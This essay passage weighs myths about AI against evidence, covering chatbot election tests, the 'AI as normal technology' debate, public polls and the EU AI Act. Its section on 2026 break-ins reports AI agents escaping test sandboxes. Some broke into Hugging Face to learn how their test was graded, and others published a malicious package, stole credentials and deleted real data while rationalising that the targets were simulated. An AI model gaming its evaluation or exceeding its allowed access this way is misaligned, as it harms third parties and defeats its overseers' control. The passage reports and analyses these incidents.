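Checking only a chatbot's first reply can mislead about its behaviour too. McQue described a test in which NPR's journalists asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three more prompts, four produced lists of candidates for a voter who had described liberal or conservative views.

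The reply to this objection is that outsiders found the errors quickly. Gardner's researchers collected 151,872 answers across 63 close races during the campaign, using questions taken from Google's search suggestions. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes how The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every county in the United States, and caught ChatGPT listing a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Officials publish the true deadlines and lists of candidates, so a tester can mark each answer right or wrong. When Anthropic objected that the nonprofit had run part of its study on Claude through a programming interface, where some safeguards may have been switched off, the nonprofit compared those results with results from the website and found them similar.

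The tests report different error rates, as expected, because the rate depends on the chatbot, the question, the language and the month. Gardner found a clear factual error in 5.1 per cent of answers to questions of all kinds about the elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a rate of nearly 36 per cent from a study that asked four chatbots a different set of questions in the spring. Gardner's team also found that 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish brought a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that researchers at MIT thought it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy.

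Researchers, then, need a large sample to learn an error rate, just as they do to learn what a gene contributes to depression. The AI sample is far cheaper and takes weeks to collect. But ordinary users are in much the same position as newspaper readers were with the depression genes, and they can keep a false picture of AI long after testers have corrected it.

### Models that outsiders cannot try

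Companies do not sell their strongest models. OpenAI attributed its work on exotic spheres to an unnamed internal model, and a developer can shelve a model before anyone outside the company has examined it. The public knows such models only through their reported effects, as it knew the gene.

Outsiders can often check an AI's results without access to the model. For example, the proof checker Lean checks a mathematical proof in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. For abilities that don't produce results outsiders can check, the main safeguard is testing by bodies like AISI, which get access to models before launch but depend on the companies to grant it.

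Outsiders can't check how the company got its result. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the origins of a proof had spread among mathematicians before OpenAI announced it in September 2026. The company denied all the allegations. Lean doesn't help in such a dispute, because it checks the argument but doesn't record how much of it came from a person. A published proof also doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, far too many to attribute to luck, but people outside the companies still couldn't calculate a success rate.

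### Where observation stops

Google's statements about whether AI is speeding up the development of AI are hard to reconcile. In October 2026, with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, Google reported no significant acceleration in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

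Both statements could be true, because AI may do a large share of the work while the work gets harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, and a chief executive explaining a fast run of product releases has an incentive to choose an exciting cause. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the capability index and the code records belong to Google. Meanwhile, the idea has reached government. After the AISI test, Narayan said that defending against attacks was getting harder because "AI is improving AI".

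Outsiders can measure whether and how quickly AI models improve, as Todd did. They can't tell from the speed alone whether AI caused it, since a laboratory might also move faster because it had bought more chips or hired more people. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need something like a comparison between laboratories that use AI heavily and similar ones that don't. Geneticists face the same problem when they try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing, so on self-improvement, at least, the contrast between AI and the gene mostly disappears.

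The case for direct checking is also weak for claims about what goes on inside a model. AISI reported in December 2026 that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. Testers can still measure performance by recording whether a model solved a problem or entered a network. But those results do not establish that the model understands, has intentions or is trying to please its user, because more than one inner process could produce the same output.

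Tests of current AI models can't measure what future models will be able to do. AISI wrote that it had "no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow. That is a reasonable summary of its results, but it doesn't measure next year's capabilities. Todd said that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back, so he often guessed halfway between, and was wrong. Legislators have the same difficulty with higher stakes, since a law on frontier AI mostly applies to models that nobody has built yet. They can start from tests of today's models, but they also have to choose whose forecast to believe.

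## The case that AI is powerful but ordinary

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI's abilities are real but reject much of what people infer from them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They thought that enthusiasts and pessimists were both wrong to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

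Critics who call AI a myth tend to doubt its abilities, and their opponents answer with test results. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept those results because they think the myth lies in what people conclude from them. A model can solve very hard mathematics problems, but concluding that it will soon replace lawyers or escape human control requires further assumptions about firms, laws and people. People are prone to a similar mistake about genes, which influence how long someone stays in school but don't settle it at conception.

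A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be surprising. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that nobody could foresee AI's social effects even three to five years ahead, and that chatbots had already surprised most observers by feeding some users' delusions. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but it would not have signalled that they oppose the belief that AI is exceptional. The word "normal" is therefore partly a debating move. Watters, who sides with those who want to refuse AI, made the same point in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

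### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into stages. Invention produces a new method or model, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation) and large numbers of law firms taking up the tool (diffusion).

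Each stage has its own delays. Electric motors did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from the motors only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. On this view, a laboratory can double the speed of invention without much changing how long a hospital or a court takes to reorganise.

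Another delay comes from what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability–reliability gap, the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet spotted the disease.

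Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it will complete 100 independent steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, that rises to 90 per cent. This explains why an impressive model can be a poor substitute for an employee. But it also weakens the expectation of gradual change, because a modest gain in reliability can make an unusable product usable.

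GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers on the American bar exam, which rewards recall of legal knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the score showed remarkably little about whether it could practise law, where the most valuable tasks are the hardest to test because they have no single correct answer.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate about dangerous AI. They would rather discuss a system's capability (what it can do) and its power (its ability to change its surroundings). Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Similarly, a model could be excellent at finance but have no power over anyone's savings until someone gives it access to a bank account.

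A catastrophe would then take two steps. An AI system would have to gain great power through its capabilities, then use that power against people's interests. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on alignment, getting a system to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing the first step by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs.

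They also expected ordinary caution to filter out bad systems. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. They therefore called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

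The argument depends on people giving AI systems their power and being able to withhold it. It is weakest for computer security, where being capable can mean being able to gain access that nobody granted.

The case also relies on people staying competitive with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to donations as a test because people often give willingly, so the result does not refute their prediction, though it is a reason to be less confident than they are about persuasion.

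### Resilience before restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb unexpected harm. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a thief. They would instead strengthen email filters, secure browsers and staff training, which work against phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

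In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure drastic if it restricts activity because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, voluntary testing before release is mild. A ban on releasing models would be severe, and they doubt it would last, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes nuclear weapons controllable. They estimate that a hostile state could match the best models within months.

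The strongest point in this case is that the two policies can work against each other. Freely available models help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but they would make an uncontrollable AI harder to contain. Concentrating AI in a few closely watched laboratories has the opposite effect. A legislator therefore can't just compromise between the two, though both camps favour some measures, such as making companies disclose more.

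### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part. OpenAI did not notice for several days. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Anthropic then disclosed break-ins during its own tests, and Meta said that its models had done something similar.

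Anthropic's cases are the best documented. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
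|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public store of Python software; 15 systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
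| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Security specialists mostly saw carelessness by companies that had run powerful attack tools without properly containing them. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that, for some of the accounts OpenAI's agents had reached, it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Yet he had also told WNYC that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking with a language model. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security company Abundant Security, said in Scientific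 American that the testing was "totally normal" but that models had become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

Many AI safety researchers saw misalignment, and Anthropic came to agree about its own cases. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, admitting that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

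Its main evidence came from replays of the Mythos 5 run, in which researchers returned to points in the record, changed what the model saw and let it continue. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual results from the run without what had come before, were much more likely to recognise a real system. An innocent misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation, because the results contained enough information to be read correctly.

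Anthropic also believed that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. The two readings are compatible, because internet access explains how a model could break in but not why it did. They lead to different fixes, though. Better isolation would have stopped all four break-ins, but it would not have changed the model, which took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in Anthropic's later simulation of the case. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

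Descriptions of the Hugging Face attack were often much more dramatic than the findings. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, collected early examples from the press, including an Associated Press line that "to be fair, James Cameron did warn us", a reference to *The Terminator*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reported Seth's criticism with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. The criticism closely fits Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because Patel inferred the civilisations from hacking that did happen.

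Some people went too far the other way. The columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, described readers who dismissed the attack as marketing or insisted that software has no intentions. He replied in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that a company whose servers are under attack will hardly care whether the attacker is sentient. He also thought that laboratories could be responsible for models they don't fully control.

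### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the incidents in September 2026. They sided mainly with the security specialists and wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do, but they disagreed that decades-old security methods would be enough. They thought known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, while controlling more capable agents would take new research, usable tools and companies organised to use them. They still expected more from control than from alignment.

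They also admitted mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company develops and tests a model, and they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

The first admission damages the original argument more than they allowed. Their 2025 guide summarized the thesis in a few sentences, one of which was that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." That was the reason for worrying less about the speed of progress. But the break-ins happened during testing, before slow adoption could protect anyone. The companies also didn't notice right away, unlike the owner of the thieving robot.

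Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the incidents nevertheless supported their "continuity hypothesis", under which bad behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless. They wrote that the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The damage was limited. But Anthropic did not discover Opus 4.6's January 2026 break-in until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it. The company found no attempt at concealment in any of its cases, so that does not explain the delay.

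The attack gave better support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about resilience. According to Platformer, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself, because the government had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' security abilities as a condition of release. It used Chinese models instead. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that restricting models would harm defenders in this way, though one case can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

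### Slow adoption and ordinary risk

Critics of the thesis that AI is powerful but ordinary object that slow spread does not make a technology ordinary. Nuclear weapons, for example, have spread slowly and very few countries have them, but they are not considered ordinary. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay, Thompson accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI was affecting jobs slowly, as earlier technologies had. But he thought its risks were abnormal because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not expect, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

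Kapoor and Narayanan conceded the central point, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They said that their case on misuse had always depended on the balance between attackers and defenders, not on slow adoption. That is a fair account of the original essay, but it means that evidence of slow adoption is no reassurance about hacking. The 2025 guide also treated the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader could accept one without the other.

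The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspected that the essay was popular mainly because people would like it to be true. A more serious problem is that the thesis is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor called its core "almost tautological" and wrote that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it. That is consistent as a claim about economic change, since they expect even rapid invention to have slow effects. But it would be too convenient as a reason for calm about every danger, and their own revisions in 2026 show that some events do count against their thesis.

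### Capability, adoption and productivity in 2026

AI capabilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, and the reliability gap has narrowed in at least one dangerous field. After the break-ins, the testing company Irregular said models still struggled to stay consistent over long sequences of actions, which helped explain why autonomous attacks were not yet routine, CTech reported. But in December, two OpenAI models passed AISI's hardest network test in every completed run.

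Generative AI has gained users quickly but has spread slowly through the workplace. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, while it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Chatbot use has grown since then, but the historian of technology Lee Vinsel wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people were taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

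The 2024 figures came with an estimate that AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. That is a quarter of the share of hours worked with AI, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 per cent more productive. By the end of 2025, people were using AI to help with about 5.7 per cent of work tasks. If the share of tasks is close to the share of hours and the 25 per cent still holds, the total gain would be about 1.4 per cent, or roughly half a percentage point for each of the three years since ChatGPT appeared.

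A gain of that size is valuable but hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that change productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 per cent in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, but that figure had been revised upward, partly because of spending on the AI build-out, according to Axios. Building data centres adds to output whether or not it makes anyone's work more productive.

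These numbers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast better than they fit any prediction of sudden transformation. But they would also fit the early years of a faster change, since the electricity figures looked unremarkable for decades before factories were rebuilt. The clearest evidence that AI was spreading faster than electricity did would be a sharp rise in the share of working hours spent using AI, followed by faster growth in output per hour across many industries.

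## What the public believes about AI

Condit asked readers how they understood the "blueprint" metaphor and found them less fatalistic about genes than critics of the metaphor had feared. Researchers have since asked tens of thousands of people similar questions about AI. Many talk about AI as if it were a person, and a few as if it were magic, but there is little sign that either habit makes them overrate what AI can do. Most think AI is advancing too fast.

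### Tools, brains and genies

From May 2023 to August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month for the best metaphor for how AI works (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They discarded answers that a chatbot seemed to have written and sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand.

| AI is like... | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
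|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | No clear change |
| A brain | 10% | No clear change |
| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A robot | 8% | Rose |
| A computer | 7% | Fell |
| A genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% | No clear change |
| A friend | 2% | Rose |
| A god | 1% | Rose |
| A thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

About 6 per cent of the answers were genies, gods or characters from folklore. More people chose the brain, the image researchers had promoted in magazines since the 1950s, but tools and search engines were just as popular.

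Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human rose by 34 per cent, and the metaphors became 41 per cent warmer but implied 8 per cent less competence. The drop in implied competence suggests that the public was not simply absorbing the companies' sales talk, which should have made AI seem more competent.

The figure for human-likeness may overstate how human people think AI is. A language model judged whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human because teachers are human. The person who wrote it may have meant only that AI answers questions. Condit's interviews about genes showed how easily a researcher can misjudge what a metaphor means to the person using it.

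People asked for a metaphor will also supply one, whereas most of Condit's 96 interviewees used none. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to a more neutral question. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and only 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

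### Who finds AI magical

In one of the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 1,006 American adults took a 25-question test on AI and then rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and "Artificial intelligence has an air of mystique" from 1 to 7. People who knew less found AI more magical, with ratings about 0.9 points higher on average for every ten fewer questions they got right. They were also more willing to let AI, rather than a human, make up a funny story or design a business plan.

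In another of the studies, with 1,000 online participants, those who knew less about AI again found it more magical and felt more awe, but they rated it as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car. They were also more afraid of what it would do to humanity. In Nelkin and Lindee's account, the gene awed people because they believed it could do so much. That belief cannot explain why the less informed felt more awe of AI, since on average they thought it could do less.

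In the last study, people who knew less about AI were keener on using it for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humour, while the better informed were keener on using it for tasks that both people and machines clearly do, such as calculation. Belief in genetic determinism similarly varied by trait among the Brazilian students who rated blood group and religion.

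These findings do not prove that ignorance causes enthusiasm, because nobody taught one group about AI and left another untaught. In the study of 1,000 people, knowledge of AI explained only about 0.5% of the variation in how receptive they were to it. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed another of the studies, in which 401 people reported which AI tools they had used in the previous six months. People who knew less were clearly more likely to have tried image generators, design services and other less common tools. The link was weak for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and statistically significant only with some choices of control variables. The reanalysis did not test the explanation based on magic.

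Tully and colleagues suggested, based on their results, that companies might do better to target customers who know little about AI and to stress how magical it seems. Nelkin had accused geneticists of using grand metaphors for a similar purpose. But when Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a European insurer whom they would target with AI products, all 36 chose customers who knew more about AI.

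### What a text can change

Sinha and other critics object to words such as "hallucination" because they expect human-like language to mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, the closest parallel yet to Condit's work on the blueprint. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

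Before and after reading, participants ranked who was to blame when AI caused harm: the user, the developer or the AI itself. They also said whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace human workers, whether safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. The wording made little or no difference. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Their views shifted substantially, and they described AI in more human terms afterwards.

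An explicit warning affected readers, but a change of vocabulary did not. This is evidence against the idea that replacing the vocabulary used to describe AI would correct the public's picture of it. The vocabulary may still matter, because the participants had presumably been reading about machines that "think" for years, and reading more careful prose once may have come too late to make a difference. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have an effect that their experiment was too short to detect.

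Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In three experiments, 10,800 people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants were also more worried about these present harms than about catastrophe.

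Hoes told the University of Zurich that talk of distant dangers need not make people less alert to the ones they already face. The experiments support this for individual readers, who can apparently worry about both. It may not hold for a newspaper's front page or a parliament's timetable, where space and time are limited.

### The polls of 2026

Most Americans in both parties think AI is developing too quickly, a level of agreement that is rare in their politics. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too quickly", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) had also found majorities with this view in both parties and in every age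 group.

Expectations are also pessimistic. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 40 per cent of adults in Pew's February survey expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16 per cent expected a positive one. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31 per cent expecting a negative effect and 23 per cent a positive one. In June, a Pew Research Center (2026) survey found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

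A public captivated by the companies' promises would not say that AI is moving too fast. But the companies' leaders have also issued warnings, and we cannot tell from the polls whether people who give this answer have a realistic picture of AI. Someone might give it after losing work to a chatbot, or after watching *The Terminator*. The answer is compatible with Todd's finding that the public expected slower progress than occurred, since a person can want AI to slow down while underestimating how fast it is moving.

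### Whether use wears the magic off

If direct experience corrects myths, heavy users of AI should see it more soberly than people who never use it. Researchers could test this directly by asking both groups Tully and colleagues' questions about magic, then following the non-users as they start using it. No such study seems to have been published, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that using AI does not make it seem less like a person. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that a large majority of users across several countries gave human attributes to a chatbot they had just talked to. Heavy and light users of AI did so to about the same degree. This fits Bender's explanation of ELIZA's appeal.

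Among Cheng and colleagues' participants, frequency of use was the best predictor of trust in AI. Experience may reassure people, or people who distrust AI may just avoid it. But adults under 30 stand out in the Pew data for their use of AI, and 48 per cent of them expected it to harm society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes became less favourable in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

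The share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Familiarity has not made the country as a whole fonder of AI, but it may have changed what people picture, since far more of them now think first of a chatbot than of a robot from a film. A product that people use at work is less mysterious than a killer robot.

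### Hostility

Nelkin and Lindee wrote mostly about awe, but an exaggerated image can also make people hostile. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe parts of the backlash against AI as a moral panic, in which public outrage at a supposed threat far exceeds the actual harm. Their evidence includes students who booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals who wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal.

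In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account, a moral panic starts with a minor incident, which the press exaggerates. Politicians and other respectable people condemn a group of outsiders, experts offer remedies, and the resulting controls outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI departs from this pattern in two ways. The people raising the alarm include the heads of the companies that build it, and the villain is an imagined super-capable machine rather than a despised group of people. They argue that alarm serves the companies, because a product that could destroy civilisation seems powerful and therefore valuable. Protesters who attack "AI" as a single thing strengthen the impression that it is one, although the word covers chatbots, climate models and much else.

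Luccioni and LaCroix consider many of the grievances behind the anger justified, including pollution from data centres' gas turbines, pressure on water supplies and the use of artists' work without permission. That makes it hard to call the reaction a "panic". Calling a reaction excessive requires measuring both the reaction and the harm, and they make a conceptual argument without measuring either. A resident who objects to turbines at the end of the street is also objecting to something specific, whatever the word "AI" means.

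Their own examples weaken their claim that alarm benefits the industry. They note that New York State and San Francisco, among others, have temporarily halted construction of data centres, which companies need in order to grow. They also repeat the argument that fear of catastrophe diverts attention from present harm, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against this, at least for individual readers. Their point about vocabulary is more convincing. If voters demand action on "AI", a politician can satisfy them with a law about chatbots that does nothing about the turbines.

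### Fate or personality

Beliefs about AI vary, and groups that favor the same image of it can have opposite attitudes toward it. Cheng and colleagues found that women and non-binary people compared AI to a genie more often than men did, and that non-white participants did so more often than white participants. Yet women trusted AI less than men did, while non-white participants trusted it more than white participants did. Among Tully and colleagues' participants, people who knew less about AI tended to be both more afraid of it and more receptive to it.

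Public views of AI resemble genetic determinism mostly in tone, because the polls show little sign of its counterpart, technological determinism. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. People who thought control impossible would be unlikely to ask for this. Respondents doubt the institutions that would control AI more than they doubt that it can be controlled. In Pew's February survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Some of them may be determinists who think no government could regulate AI, but the questions do not distinguish them from people who just have a low opinion of Congress.

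Genetic essentialism is a closer match. Many users attribute human qualities to chatbots, and more experience with chatbots does not seem to change this. But genetic essentialism treated people as less than persons, while these users treat a program as more like a person.

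## Whether AI's image shaped European law

Public opinion of AI affects legislation only if it influences the people who write the laws. The European Union's AI Act is a good test of this because officials worked on it both before and after ChatGPT made AI famous in November 2022. If public fascination produced the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products, those rules should appear only in drafts written after ChatGPT's release.

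The European Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then each adopt a position. The three institutions negotiate the final text.

| Date | Stage | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Outside the Act unless part of a high-risk application |
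| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Some duties for systems with possible high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk duties, with details left to a later Commission act |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Direct duties for providers of "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Compromise | Basic duties for all providers, stricter ones for the most capable models |
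| August 2026 | Enforcement begins | Commission can demand information, test models, order them off the market and fine providers |

### The drafts before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use. A company that screened job applicants with AI would face strict duties, while one that filtered spam would not. A model that could do both had no clear place. Uuk writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, pointed out this gap in August 2021. Uuk works for the institute and helped to shape the rules, so he has a reason to stress how early it spotted the problem, but the Council's drafts support his timeline.

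The Council's first response to general-purpose AI systems was a November 2021 proposal by Slovenia, then its chair, to exclude them from the Act unless someone used them in a high-risk application (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). France, the next chair, reversed this with new articles that imposed some duties on systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). The French draft defined general-purpose systems by functions such as image recognition, question answering and translation (Council of the EU, 2022).

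The draft was written six months before ChatGPT's release, so it can't have been a response to public fascination with ChatGPT. Technical change can explain it, because by then one model could do several different jobs and a law organised by use had no rule for such a model. Campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute may have brought a more alarming picture of AI to the discussion, but the French definition reads like a list of software features.

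The Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. It was a week from finishing the text when ChatGPT launched, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. According to a Council press release, some of the duties for high-risk AI would also apply to general-purpose AI, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and written a separate act.

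The Council said this would take account of technical feasibility and market developments. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, instead stresses pressure from technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that used their models. The two explanations can both be true, since a government unsure how to regulate something is easier to persuade to wait.

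### From ChatGPT to the compromise

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. By March, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Fascination is a plausible cause, because the proposal described ChatGPT almost exactly, though Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022.

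It is hard to separate fascination from information, though. A legislator who tried ChatGPT might be overawed, but would also learn that one model could do many jobs, which the 2021 proposal had not properly addressed. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI's lobbyists had shown her what ChatGPT could do and then called for "flexibility". Walter Gilbert had used a compact disc for a similar purpose when he spoke about the genome, but his audiences could not test it as legislators could test ChatGPT.

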